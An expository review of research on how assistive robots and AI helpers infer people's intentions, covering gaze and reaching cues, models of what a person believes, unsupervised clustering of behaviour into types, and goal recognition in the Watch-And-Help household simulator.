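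The 2026 paper reports that the robot wrongly responded to 95.5 per cent of these movements when it used neither gaze nor reaching, 77.3 per cent with reaching alone, 31.8 per cent with gaze alone, and 13.6 per cent with both. These percentages would fit a test with as few as 22 such movements, in which case adding reaching to gaze cut the false alarms from seven to three. It makes sense that adding reaching would help, since someone who glances at the robot while stirring a pot isn't reaching towards it.

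Hand movement adds less when it is clear that the person is acting and the helper only has to work out which object they want. In the virtual reality experiment, a model that used gaze and whether the gripper was holding something did almost as well as one that also used hand movement. According to Robohub, people looked at the target before the path of their hand showed which object it was.

Adding gaze to hand-movement data helps more than adding hand movement to gaze data. In *Gaze-Guided 3D Hand Motion Prediction for Detecting Intent in Egocentric Grasping Tasks*, He, Zhang and Stienen (2025) found that gaze improved predictions of hand movement most when the model had only a few frames of input. Gaze can also show where a person is taking an object. In *MoGaze*, Kratzer, Bihlmaier and colleagues (2020) recorded people laying and clearing a table, and they show a person carrying a plate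 and looking at where it will go before reaching the table. A helper that could detect this glance could tell whether the plate was going to the table or the sink before the person turned.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze2HOI*, measured the benefit of gaze in more detail. From one second of video from a camera worn by the person, a vision-language model predicted what each hand would do next, including the action, the object, the part of the object and the purpose. If the person was about to put something down, the model also marked where. The whole answer was correct in 72.7 per cent of clips without gaze and 82.3 per cent with it.

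A second model used these answers to predict how the hands and objects would move. With gaze as an input, it directed 92 per cent of reaches to the right object, up from 81 per cent without gaze, and placed 45 per cent of objects within 5 cm of the true position, up from 27 per cent. When the researchers supplied the true intention and destination, the model placed 96 per cent of objects within 5 cm, so most of the remaining error came from not knowing exactly where the person meant to put the object. These figures count the best of five predictions for each clip, and a helper couldn't know in advance which prediction was best. The researchers also removed clips without a complete interaction, so the results don't show how often an idle look would mislead the model.

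Combining several weaker cues can help when eye tracking isn't available. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), describes a system that used the directions of a person's head and hand, along with the hand's movement, to predict which object they would reach for. It was 85 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than the best single cue. A robot arm used the predictions to change its plan and keep out of the person's way.

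### How unseen help creates a false belief

Suppose a person leaves a cup on the worktop and goes to the fridge for milk. While their back is turned, a robot moves the cup to the table. This helps set the table, but the person still believes the cup is on the worktop. They will go back there, find it gone, and have to search for it or fetch another.

If the robot then assumes that the person knows the cup has moved, it might wrongly conclude that they are walking to the worktop for the bread bin. To avoid this, the robot needs a separate record of where the person believes things are, and should update it only when the person has had a chance to see the change.

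### Inferring how much a person can see

A robot could also avoid the problem by moving the cup while the person can see it. *In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that adjusts a robot's existing plans to do this. The filter treats the person's field of view as a cone centred on the direction they are facing. The robot knows that direction but has to infer the cone's width from the person's actions.

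The robot starts with a probability for each possible width. After every action, it works out what the person would have seen with each width and how likely they would then have been to act as they did. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(width | actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | history, width) × previous P(width)

For example, suppose a person needs a plate and there is one 25 degrees to their left. They can't see it with a 30-degree field of view, which extends 15 degrees to each side, but they can with a 60- or 90-degree view. Suppose also that the person walks past the plate with probability 0.8 if they can't see it and 0.1 if they can (these numbers are invented). If the three widths were equally probable at first, then after the person walks past, the probability of the 30-degree view rises to 0.8 and the other two fall to 0.1 each. This inference works only if the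 person needs a plate, which is why Fu and colleagues argue that a robot should infer the person's view and task together.

The robot then takes the actions that its existing policy rates most highly and simulates what would happen after each one. In the cooking test, it looked 12 steps ahead. It calculates how much of that time it would spend in the person's view, averaged over the possible widths according to their probabilities, and chooses the action with the lowest score:

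score = −log(probability of the action under the existing policy) + λ × expected share of time in view

The designer sets λ. A negative value favours staying in view, a positive value favours staying out of view, and zero leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose the policy gives one route a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the robot would be visible for 10 per cent of the first and 70 per cent of the second. With λ at −1, the scores are 0.41 and 0.22, so the robot takes the second route, which has the lower score. To protect the task, the filter rejects actions that would take much longer than the original plan. It also does nothing until the robot's estimate of the width is fairly certain.

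Twelve people tried the filter in a version of Overcooked and in a driving game. The screen showed each of them only a 30- or 60-degree view. In the driving game, the filter controlled the surrounding cars.

| | No filter | Out of view | In view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: subtasks completed per person | 3.17 | 5.67 | 11.75 |
| Cooking: dishes delivered by all 12 people | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Driving: collisions per session | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
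| Driving: distance in metres | 1,779 | 1,855 | 1,733 |

In the kitchen, staying in view more than tripled the number of subtasks people completed, and 10 of the 12 participants liked that robot best. The rules of the game probably exaggerated the benefit. Participants could choose to look for an item only after they had seen the robot carrying it, so a robot that stayed out of sight also removed options from their menu. The unfiltered robot was also a poor partner, and even the out-of-view filter improved on it, which suggests some of the gain came from disrupting bad plans. With simulated people and the same policy, staying in view raised deliveries from 0.69 to 1.06 out of three.

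In the driving game, the cars did better by staying out of view, often by speeding up and leaving the road clear, while cars that stayed in view tended to get in the way. Seven of the 12 people preferred the out-of-view cars, although the differences in collisions and distance were small for so few drivers. Being seen seems to matter most when the robot's action changes what the person should do next. For example, someone about to pour a drink needs to know that their cup has moved, but may not need to watch the robot take out the rubbish.

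Fu and colleagues measured how well people performed, but did not report how often the filter inferred the right width. The filter assumes that the width stays the same, so it can't represent someone who faces the worktop attentively and then becomes absorbed in a phone call. It also doesn't record which objects the person has seen.

### Keeping a record of what a person believes

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that keeps two maps of the household. One map holds its estimate of where each object is, and the other holds its estimate of where the person thinks each object is. The two maps start out the same.

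The robot updates its own map whenever its camera detects objects. It matches them to remembered objects of the same kind so that the total distance the objects would have moved is as small as possible. If it remembers one cup by the sink and another upstairs, and then sees a cup on the kitchen table, it infers that the cup by the sink has moved.

To update the person's map, the robot first estimates where the person is and which way their torso is facing, because head direction is unreliable across a room. It then works out their likely route from where it last saw them. For each point on the route, it finds the objects in its own map that would have been in the person's field of view and not behind a wall. It assumes the person saw those objects, updates them in the person's map, and leaves the rest where they were.

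In the cup example, the person's map would keep the cup on the worktop until they faced the table. Because every object in the map always has a location, the map can't represent someone who has seen that the worktop is empty but doesn't know where the cup went, which is when they would most need to be told.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated house where someone had moved most of the objects while the occupant was out. The occupant then came home and walked through the rooms for about a minute while the robot followed. On average, the robot's estimate of where the occupant believed an object to be was off by 36 cm. Limitations of the simulator caused errors of up to 25 cm even when nothing had moved. Even with an average error of 36 cm, a few estimates could have been in the wrong room. Reconstructing the occupant's route made no clear difference, since the error was 34.5 cm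 without it.

The robot could then compare its two maps to find objects that the person was wrong about, and ask a language model which of them mattered for an activity such as washing the dishes. When the model was given one object at a time and reasoned before answering, its precision was 0.77 and its recall 0.41. When it was given the whole list at once, precision fell to 0.56 and recall rose to 0.86. Kolb and colleagues favour the first method because they expect people to prefer missing some reminders to receiving irrelevant ones. They scored the answers against their own list of relevant objects and did not test the reminders on real people.

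The simulated occupant also noticed and remembered everything in view. The best source of evidence about real people's beliefs is an earlier study by two of the same researchers, Kolb and Feigh (2024), *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*. Thirty people played a version of Overcooked that showed them only part of the kitchen. Every 30 seconds the game paused and they answered two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups they could make. A model answered the same questions using only what had been in each player's view.

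The model's answers matched the players' answers 55 to 75 per cent of the time, counting some near misses as half right. The players' answers matched the true state of the kitchen about as well, so tracking what players could see was hardly better than assuming they knew everything. Kolb and Feigh concluded that players had quickly seen most of the changes that mattered but had not always remembered them. Replacing the model's handwritten rules with GPT-4 gave similar or slightly better agreement, so the main weakness was probably the record of what players knew.

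More changes would happen out of a person's view in a larger house, so tracking what they have seen should be more useful there. But people will also forget things, and a robot that assumes they remember everything they have faced will sometimes say nothing when they need a reminder.

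## Finding types of people, subgoals and intentions without labels

A recording of someone at work doesn't show what they intended. Researchers can ask them, but asking about every step takes a long time. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, did this with 50 people, who worked in pairs over text chat. One person had a map with a route on it, and the other tried to draw the same route on a map that showed only the landmarks. The software paused three times to ask each person what they and their partner were trying to do. Afterwards, each person went through screenshots of their actions, explained every action aloud and answered four multiple-choice questions about it. This produced 2,987 labelled actions, about 60 per person, and the participants' gift cards alone cost $1,250.

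People who explain their actions afterwards may also misremember or make up a sensible reason. Chen and colleagues compared what people said during the task with their later explanations of the same part. The average similarity in meaning was 0.43, compared with 0.33 when the explanations came from other people at the same point in the task. The labels preserve some of what each person was thinking, but much of the similarity comes from the task itself.

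The language models in the study weren't much help in filling in missing labels. Four of them, including GPT-5.5, received the record of the task so far and the person's earlier answers, and had to pick the reason for the next action from a short list. They were right 23 to 32 per cent of the time for the people who had the route, and 52 to 60 per cent for the people drawing it. A small model trained on the labels reached 65 to 70 per cent for the people drawing the route, but did no better than the language models for the people who had it.

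Without labels, researchers can still look for groups in the recordings, and then ask whether the groups match anything that people intended.

### Sorting people with a mixture model

Suppose four people each lay six places at a table. After each of the first five plates, they either add a fork beside it or put down another plate. Out of these five choices, Ann adds a fork 0 times, Bill once, Carol four times and Dev five times.

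A *mixture model* assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group behaves in its own way. The probability of what a person did is then an average over the groups:

P(sequence) = sum over groups of P(group) × P(sequence | group)

This example has two equally common groups, each with an unknown probability of adding a fork after a plate. We could find these probabilities by counting if we knew the groups, or work out the groups with Bayes' rule if we knew the probabilities. Since we know neither, *expectation-maximisation* (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

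Suppose the guesses are 0.4 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2. Bill added one fork and skipped four, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.052 in group 1 and 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.015 in group 2, so he belongs to group 1 with probability 0.77. The same calculation gives 0.88 for Ann, 0.23 for Carol and 0.12 for Dev. EM then recalculates the guess for group 1, weighting each person's choices by these probabilities. This gives 2.27 forks in 10 choices, so the new guess is 0.23.

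| | Group 1 adds a fork | Group 2 adds a fork | Probability that Bill is in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| After one round | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| After two rounds | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.998 |
| After three rounds | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

Ann and Bill end up in the group that puts out the plates first, and Carol and Dev in the group that finishes one place at a time. A faster version, *hard EM*, assigns each person entirely to their most probable group in every round, and here it would reach 0.10 and 0.90 after one round. Both versions depend on the starting guess. If both numbers start at 0.5, they never change, and in larger problems EM can end with a poor grouping, so researchers usually run it many times from random starts.

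Nothing in the calculation refers to intentions, so EM would find the same two groups even if all four people had the same preferences but only Carol and Dev had the forks within reach.

### When to drill

Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, used hard EM in a task where a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. They wanted to infer how the person liked to work, specifically when the person would like the robot to drill. To show their preferences, 18 people swapped roles with the robot and did the drilling while it placed the screws. Each person gave three demonstrations, which made 54 sequences.

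The method describes each group by a table that gives, for every action, the probability of each next action. The probability of a sequence under a table is the product of the entries for its steps. EM assigns every sequence to the table that makes it most probable, then recalculates each table by counting the steps in the sequences assigned to it.

More groups always fit the recordings at least as well, so the method needs a reason to stop adding them. Nikolaidis and colleagues used the *Bayesian information criterion*:

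score = log-likelihood − ½ × (number of parameters) × log(number of sequences)

With six possible actions and 54 sequences, each extra table adds 30 parameters and a penalty of about 60 points. An extra group therefore has to improve the fit a lot, and a small set of recordings can support only a few groups, however varied people are. The researchers tried every number of groups from two to ten, with 20 runs each. Because they started at two, the method couldn't have found that everyone worked in the same way.

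The algorithm chose two groups. People in one placed every screw before any drilling began, and people in the other had each screw drilled as soon as it was in place. An expert who didn't know how the algorithm worked sorted the recordings by hand and named the groups "safe" and "efficient". When the researchers left out one person at a time and assigned that person to a group, the result agreed with the expert's label 96.5 per cent of the time on average.

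This is good agreement on an easy problem. Nikolaidis and colleagues credit it to the clear separation between the two ways of working. A supervisor could have told them apart with a simple rule: check whether drilling began before the last screw was in place. The advantage of clustering is that nobody had to think of the rule beforehand.

### From a group to a robot's behaviour

The robot needs to know more than its partner's group to decide what to do when the task takes a course that no one demonstrated. For each group, the method therefore uses *inverse reinforcement learning* to learn a *reward function*, which gives every state of the task a score. Like inverse planning, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act to get what they want, but it searches for scores that explain their behaviour and doesn't need a list of goals.

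The score is a weighted sum of features of the state. The method first measures how often each feature occurs in the group's demonstrations. It then measures the same features for a random behaviour and sets the weights according to the difference. For example, if the robot often drills beside an empty hole under the random behaviour but never does in the "safe" group's demonstrations, that feature gets a negative weight. The method then finds the behaviour that scores highest under the new weights, compares the features again, and repeats the process until a blend of the behaviours it has tried matches the group's.

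The robot then has to act without knowing which type of person its partner is. Its planner is a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, a model in which some variables are visible (here, the task's progress) and others are hidden (the partner's type). The robot keeps a probability for each type, updates it using Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the task. If drilling early would lose much more reward with a safe partner than it would gain with an efficient one, the robot should wait even when its partner is probably efficient.

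The robot could tell little about when someone wanted a screw drilled from watching them place it, so each new partner first gave three demonstrations, which the robot used to set its initial probabilities. In a second task, the robot held a large box while a person refinished two of its sides, and it could learn the person's preference from their movements. Demonstrations from six people had fallen into two groups, left side first and right side first. In one run, the person set off to the right and then moved to the left. The robot kept the box still until it was fairly certain which side they wanted first, then moved it left and turned it towards them.

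The researchers also simulated drilling partners who placed screws in a more and more random order. An earlier method, which learned only from the current partner's demonstrations, did worse as the order became more random, but the new method didn't. It performed about as well as a version with groups and rewards that an expert had written by hand.

### Trials with the box

The larger trials used the box task. In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) learned four groups from 15 people's demonstrations, then tested the robot with 36 others. Each participant worked with the robot when it followed their spoken commands, when it used the learned planner, and when it used a planner whose groups and rewards came from an expert. The analysis covered 30 people, because two had left out part of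 a questionnaire and the researchers removed four more at random to keep the test groups equal in size.

Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used either planner than when they gave it commands. They also found it more responsive with the learned planner than with the expert's. Nikolaidis and colleagues think this is because the expert grouped people by where they finished, while the algorithm used the whole sequence of actions.

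The saving in time was less clear. The task took 102.8 seconds on average with the learned planner, 107.4 with commands and 111.4 with the expert's planner, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Everyone worked from four positions around the box, and the result depended on the position. In two of them, the learned planner was significantly faster than commands because people had trouble working out how to turn the box. In another, it was significantly slower because a few simple commands were enough. Some participants preferred to stay in control, and people who gave commands quickly tended to like giving them.

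The same person could also belong to different groups within a few minutes, so the four groups weren't types of people. The groups differed in whether the box moved left or right, and in whether it tilted and moved down. Participants' preferences depended on where the researchers had asked them to stand. This hardly matters here, since the robot only has to put the box in the right place. But a robot that remembered someone as a "left and tilted" person would make mistakes when that person stood somewhere else.

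### Letting the number of groups grow

*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) combines grouping with inverse planning. It models an intention as a sequence of subgoals on the way to a destination, without fixing the number of different sequences in advance.

Their example is a warehouse with three destinations and nine items in three rows. Each job has one or more lists of items, with at most one item from each row, and the worker has to collect everything on one of these lists for every delivery. Workers may also pick up an extra item if it adds no steps to their route. An observer who sees a worker pass item 5 can't tell from that alone whether it was on the list.

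Under this model, a worker who goes out of their way for item 5 almost certainly needed it. The model assumes that workers follow the softmax rule with β at 6, and that each step lowers the value by 2. A step in the wrong direction also requires a step back, so it lowers the value by 4 and is about e²⁴, or 26 billion, times less probable than a direct step.

Repeated coincidences are also evidence. If a quarter of the shortest routes to a destination happen to pass item 1, a path through item 1 is four times more probable if the item was on the list than if it wasn't. Five such paths are 1,024 times more probable.

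To decide how many lists there are, the model uses the *Chinese restaurant process*. The name comes from an imaginary restaurant with endless tables, where each new customer is more likely to join a table that already has many people. Here the customers are paths and the tables are item lists. If the model has already assigned *N* paths, the probabilities for the next one, before considering where it goes, are:

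P(an existing list) = (number of paths using that list) ÷ (*N* + α)

P(a new list) = α ÷ (*N* + α)

Nakahashi and colleagues set α to 0.015. Suppose seven paths are already assigned, five to one list and two to another. The eighth path has a prior probability of 0.713 of joining the larger list, 0.285 of joining the smaller one, and 0.002 of starting a new one. The model then multiplies each prior by how well the list explains the path, averaging over all possible lists for a new one. A path that fits an existing list will nearly always join it, but a path with a detour to an item on neither list will start a new one, because the existing lists explain the detour so poorly that a new list is more probable despite its low prior.

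The number of groups can therefore grow with the data, but the designer's choice of α controls how readily it grows. Before observing where any of eight paths go, the expected number of lists is 1.04 if α is 0.015 and 2.7 if α is 1.

To fit the model, a program gives every path its own list, then repeatedly reassigns the paths one at a time and redraws the lists. A list's estimated probability is the share of rounds in which it appears.

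Twenty-nine people saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs and judged how many lists each job had and which items were on them. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.973 with the share of people who chose each list. The correlation fell to 0.644 when the model considered each path separately, and to 0.495 for a simpler rule that treated everything a worker passed as part of the list. In one job, every path detoured to item 5 and also passed various other items. People and the full model inferred a list with only item 5, while the alternatives inferred more lists than were needed to explain the paths.

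### The Worker and the Helper

Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a Helper that uses these lists. It first learns the lists for each destination from the complete paths of earlier deliveries. It then watches a Worker start a new delivery and calculates the probability that each item in the third row is on the current list. Once an item's probability passes a threshold, the Helper shows the Worker which item it has chosen and goes to fetch it. The Worker then replans their route without that item. If no item passes the threshold, the Helper does nothing.

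The Worker scores 100 points for completing a delivery and loses 2 for each step. After seeing only a few earlier paths, the Helper raised the score almost as much as a Helper that knew the true lists. Its results also varied less from run to run than those of the simpler methods. This consistency matters because a person can't plan around a helper that sometimes fetches the wrong item.

The simulated Workers always took the best route and changed their plans as soon as they saw the Helper's choice. Real people take wrong turns, and with β set this high, a model would probably interpret a wrong turn as a trip to collect something. The Helper used a lower β of 2, but one step in the wrong direction was still nearly 3,000 times less probable than a direct one. The model also gives a list a higher prior the more often workers have used it, regardless of its efficiency, although Nakahashi and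 colleagues acknowledge that people tend to choose the easier of several ways to do a job.

### Two seconds in a wheelchair

The warehouse model needs a map, a set of possible subgoals and movements on a grid. But a person driving a powered wheelchair produces a continuous stream of joystick readings, and there is no list of their possible destinations. Zolotas and Demiris (2021), in *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference*, used a neural network to find groups in this kind of data.

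The network is a *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder compresses a recording into a small set of numbers, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the recording from them. Training makes the rebuilt recording more accurate while keeping the numbers close to a chosen distribution, which encourages similar recordings to have similar numbers.

Zolotas and Demiris divided the numbers into sixteen that can change at every moment of the recording and sixteen that stay fixed throughout. The fixed numbers are meant to represent what the driver is trying to do, and the changing ones the small adjustments along the way. Only the fixed numbers come from a mixture model. To generate a recording, the network picks a group, draws the fixed numbers from that group's distribution, and then draws the changing numbers one step at a time. To infer an intention, it estimates which group a recording most probably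 came from.

Eight healthy people drove the wheelchair through three indoor layouts, following arrows on a screen. The researchers cut the data into 8,883 two-second recordings, each containing the joystick's commands and laser measurements of the distance to obstacles in 360 directions. In recordings this short, an intention can only be a manoeuvre such as reversing or turning left, not a longer-term goal such as going to the kitchen.

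For testing, the researchers wrote rules to label each recording, without asking the drivers what they intended. The rules assigned one of six manoeuvres, based on how the wheelchair moved, and "narrow" or "wide", based on how close the obstacles were, giving 12 possible labels. The table shows how often each method gave the right label in a layout it hadn't trained on.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
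| Network trained directly on the labels | 56.3% |
| Autoencoder with changing numbers only | 65.1% |
| Autoencoder with fixed and changing numbers, no groups | 73.2% |
| Zolotas and Demiris | 82.3% |

The 82.3 per cent comes from a separate classifier that had access to the labels, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the groups. For each new recording, the classifier finds the training recordings with the most similar fixed numbers and takes their most common label. The result shows that the fixed numbers contain information about the manoeuvre and the surroundings, and that forming groups during training probably helped. It doesn't show that each group corresponds to a manoeuvre.

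A more direct measure is *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if two groupings are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly, whatever the groups are called. With 13 groups the score was 0.264, the highest for the seven numbers of groups that the researchers tried. But 36 groups scored 0.26 and 16 scored 0.244, so there was little evidence that 13 was best. The researchers chose 13 partly because it was close to the number of labels.

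Some of the groups looked like manoeuvres. One contained most of the reversing, and two others matched turning on the spot to the left and to the right. But these groups also contained mostly "narrow" recordings, while two groups of mainly forward driving were mostly "wide". The laser measurements were part of the input, so the network could lower its error by grouping recordings by room. This also improved its test score, because half of each label described the room.

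The network's design also affected which information ended up in the fixed numbers. In an earlier comparison, accuracy fell from 77.9 to 22.9 per cent when the researchers gave the network 64 changing numbers instead of 16. The 64 changing numbers could probably represent almost everything, which left little for the fixed ones to represent.

Zolotas and Demiris then estimated how often a wheelchair that used these predictions would have wrongly taken over. They assumed their experienced drivers, who never hit anything, hadn't needed help. Their network would have intervened significantly less often than a method based on the wheelchair keeping its current speed and direction. But compared with the autoencoder that had only changing numbers, it was significantly better in just one of the three layouts. The groups may still be useful when its predictions are uncertain, because the network can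 represent a strict left turn and a forward left turn as separate possibilities. The wheelchair never shared control with anyone in this study, so its effect on drivers is unknown.

### Whether the groups are intentions

In each of these studies, something other than intention could produce the same groups. The position of the person's feet explained much of the difference in the box task, and the width of the corridor explained some of it in the wheelchair study. Skill can also affect the groups. A beginner who finishes one place setting at a time for fear of forgetting a fork looks like an expert who prefers to work that way, but only the beginner would benefit from a reminder. If the recordings include timing, a slow cook and a fast cook making the same dinner may end up in different groups.

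There may be more than one right number of groups. *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021) found that people's preferences for assembling furniture fell into groups at more than one level of detail. For example, two people might both attach the shelves before the back panel but put in the screws in a different order. A robot needs the broad groups to decide which panel to bring and the fine ones when handing over screws. In an online experiment, using both levels to help people made the work more efficient.

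A more basic problem, which better data about people's movements may not remove, is that several different sets of subtasks can produce the same behaviour. Seo and Unhelkar (2025) point this out in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, where they used EM to learn the hidden subtasks of simulated team members, such as which of several work sites each one was heading for. They say that without any labels it is impossible to match the learned subtasks to the real ones. When they labelled 20 per cent of the recordings, their method identified the current subtask 57 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 50 per cent for guessing. They still had to specify the set of possible subtasks in advance.

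Their results also show that a model can perform well even if its hidden subtasks mean nothing. In a task with three work sites, agents trained without labels earned an average reward of 27.0, agents trained with some labels earned 27.3, and the team they were imitating earned 28.7. The two sets of agents earned almost the same reward, but only the version trained with some labels could tell a partner which site a teammate was heading for.

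A good test of whether a group represents an intention would keep the intention the same and change everything else. If someone wants the plates out first, they should stay in the same group after the forks move to another drawer. Testing the wheelchair in a new layout was a step in this direction, but the labels changed with the layout. Another test would be to ask people what they intended, as Chen and colleagues did, for a small sample of their actions. Labelling 20 per cent of the actions in a study of that size would take about 600 labels instead of 3,000.

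### Groups that only have to be useful

A helper may not need to interpret the types of partner it finds if it can learn how to respond to each one. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) takes this approach in a version of Overcooked with two recipes and extra points for fast delivery. A variational autoencoder compresses recordings of many AI players, and k-means clustering sorts the results into types. The helper then learns to work with each type by practising with simulated partners of that type.

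With a new partner, the helper uses every type to predict the partner's next action, and gives more weight to the types that predict well. After each update, it divides 40 per cent of the total weight equally among all the types, so with 11 types, no type's weight can fall below 0.036. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, a type that had predicted poorly for two minutes would have a probability so close to zero that the helper might not consider it again before the game ended. When the researchers switched to a different simulated partner halfway through a game, a version without this sharing failed to adjust and scored fewer points.

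The number of types had a large effect on the score:

| Types | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 651 |
| 2 | 702 |
| 4 | 620 |
| 8 | 741 |
| 11 | 866 |
| 14 | 725 |
| 16 | 649 |

Using four or 16 types was no better than using one. The researchers had chosen 11 before looking at these scores, using a measure of how much closer each recording is to its own group than to the next nearest group. The number chosen this way also scored best, which is encouraging, but this was a single comparison and some of the scores were quite uncertain.

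In the trial with people, 119 participants each played a four-minute game with this helper and with two others. Teams scored significantly more with this helper than with either alternative, and participants rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the simpler of the two. But in a kitchen where each player could do only part of the work, it scored 57 with simulated partners, while the simpler helper scored 79.

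All 11 types came from AI players, which the researchers trained to seek or avoid jobs such as washing plates and chopping. The researchers didn't check whether the human participants fitted these types, or what the participants were trying to do. The higher scores suggest that at least some of the learned responses suited people, but a person who plays unlike any of the AI players will still get the response meant for the nearest type.

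*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) groups the helper's own behaviour together with the partner's. Each learned skill pairs a stretch of the partner's behaviour with a response to it. In games with people, teams earned 22 to 47 per cent more reward than with an earlier method. Grouping behaviour this way is more practical because two kinds of partner who need the same help don't have to be separated, but the groups are less closely tied to the partner's intentions. A skill that works well with someone who is fetching onions may have nothing to do with why they are fetching them, and would be of little use if they started making a different soup.

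These methods also need many recordings of the same task, from people or simulated players, before they can find any groups. A robot in a new home may see its owner lay the table only once before it has to help.

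## Watching one demonstration and helping in another home

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a helper can watch a simulated person do a household task once, from start to finish, and then help that person do the same task in a different apartment. In most earlier work on robots that collaborate with people, both partners knew the goal from the start, or it came from a short list. Here the helper has to infer the goal from one demonstration and then act on it in an apartment it has never explored.

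### The simulated home

Puig and colleagues built VirtualHome-Social, a simulator with seven apartments where several characters can act at once. At each step, a character can walk at most one metre or interact with an object in view, for example by opening it, grabbing it or putting it down. It has an average of 167 actions to choose from. It can see only what is in the same room and not inside a closed container.

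A goal is a list of two to eight predicates, for example two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Any plate will do, because a predicate names a type of object. This is why a goal can carry over to another home, where the plates and the table are in different places. There are 30 possible predicates, which belong to five activities:

| Activity | Objects | Where they belong |
|---|---|---|
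| Setting the table | Plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses | Dinner table |
| Washing dishes | The same four | Dishwasher |
| Putting away groceries | Cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine | Fridge |
| Preparing a meal | The same seven, and a coffee pot | Dinner table |
| Reading with a snack | Cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine | Coffee table |

The reading activity can also require the person to hold a book and sit on the sofa. Apart from the book and the coffee pot, every object listed in the table has at least two possible destinations, so seeing someone pick up a wine glass isn't enough to tell what they want.

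The simulated person, or *main agent*, knows the goal but not where objects are. It keeps a probability for every place each object could be, starting with all places equally likely. At each step it updates these probabilities from what it sees, draws one possible arrangement of the home from them, and plans as if that arrangement were real. It chooses its next subgoal, such as putting a particular plate on the table, using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many sequences of subgoals and concentrates on the promising ones. A second planner then works backwards from the chosen subgoal to find an action that is possible now, and the main agent takes that action before planning again.

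Because the main agent acts on one guess at a time, it sometimes looks in the wrong cupboard, which is a fairly human mistake. Eight people watched videos of the agent and of characters that real people had controlled, and rated how far they agreed that each behaved like a human. The agent averaged 3.38 out of five and the human-controlled characters 3.72, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But some raters noticed that the agent occasionally searched the rooms in an odd order.

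Puig and colleagues use 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. The test goals combine predicates in ways that do not occur in training, and the helping takes place in two apartments that were also kept out of training. Each goal in the first test set belongs to a single activity, while each goal in the second mixes two, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. An attempt ends when every predicate in the goal is true or after 250 steps.

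### Recognising the goal

The goal recogniser is a neural network that predicts the goal directly from behaviour. For each step of the demonstration, it receives a list of the visible objects, their states and their positions relative to each other. A Transformer, a type of network that relates each item in its input to all the others, summarises the list. A second network, which keeps a memory between steps, processes the summaries in order. The recogniser averages the results over the demonstration and passes the average to 30 classifiers, one for each predicate. Each classifier estimates how many objects its predicate requires, with zero meaning that the predicate isn't part of the goal.

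Puig and colleagues trained the recogniser on 5,303 further demonstrations labelled with the true goal. They also trained versions that received only the last observation, or the main agent's actions instead of the visible objects. On the first test set, the scores were as follows (the F1 scores are calculated from the other two columns):

| What the recogniser received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
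|---|---|---|---|
| Visible objects at every step | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Visible objects at the last step only | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| The main agent's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The last observation is a poorer guide to the person's goal than the full demonstration, even though the person has achieved the goal by then. A plate that was on the table from the start looks the same as one the person has just put there, and some of the person's work may be out of sight in another room.

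The near-perfect score from actions is less impressive than it looks, because an action such as putting a plate on the dinner table contains nearly the whole predicate, and the planner that produces every demonstration has little reason to put things anywhere else. Counting what the main agent put where would probably do almost as well. The recogniser also always gets the complete demonstration, so it never has to solve the harder problem of guessing that someone will want plates while they are still taking out the forks.

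It also gets an exact list of the objects, which a robot would have to extract from video. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WatchAct*, tested how well current systems handle real recordings. They filmed people handling objects on a table and paired each of 3,000 cases with an instruction and a matching simulated scene. For instance, after watching someone take spice jars out of a drawer, a robot might have to put them back where they came from. The system first writes a plan of picking, placing, opening and closing actions, and a program checks whether it would achieve the goal.

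Plans written by four human annotators worked 97.1 per cent of the time, while those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of nine vision-language models, worked 36.8 per cent of the time. Even with correct plans, a robot-control model called π0.5 completed only 21.5 per cent of the tasks in simulation. With Gemini's plans it completed 16.3 per cent in simulation and 14.0 per cent on a real robot arm. The comparison with Watch-And-Help is loose, because the instruction reveals part of the goal and many of the tasks test memory for the order of events. The results date from June 2026, and newer models may do better. But they suggest that a recogniser's score when given a perfect list of objects is a poor guide to its performance with a camera.

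### Planning with the inferred goal

The most capable helper that Puig and colleagues tested uses the same kind of planner as the main agent, with its own beliefs about where things are. It takes the list of inferred predicates, chooses one to work on, finds the next action, and replans at every step. If the list includes two plates and the main agent has already put one out, the helper can look for the other.

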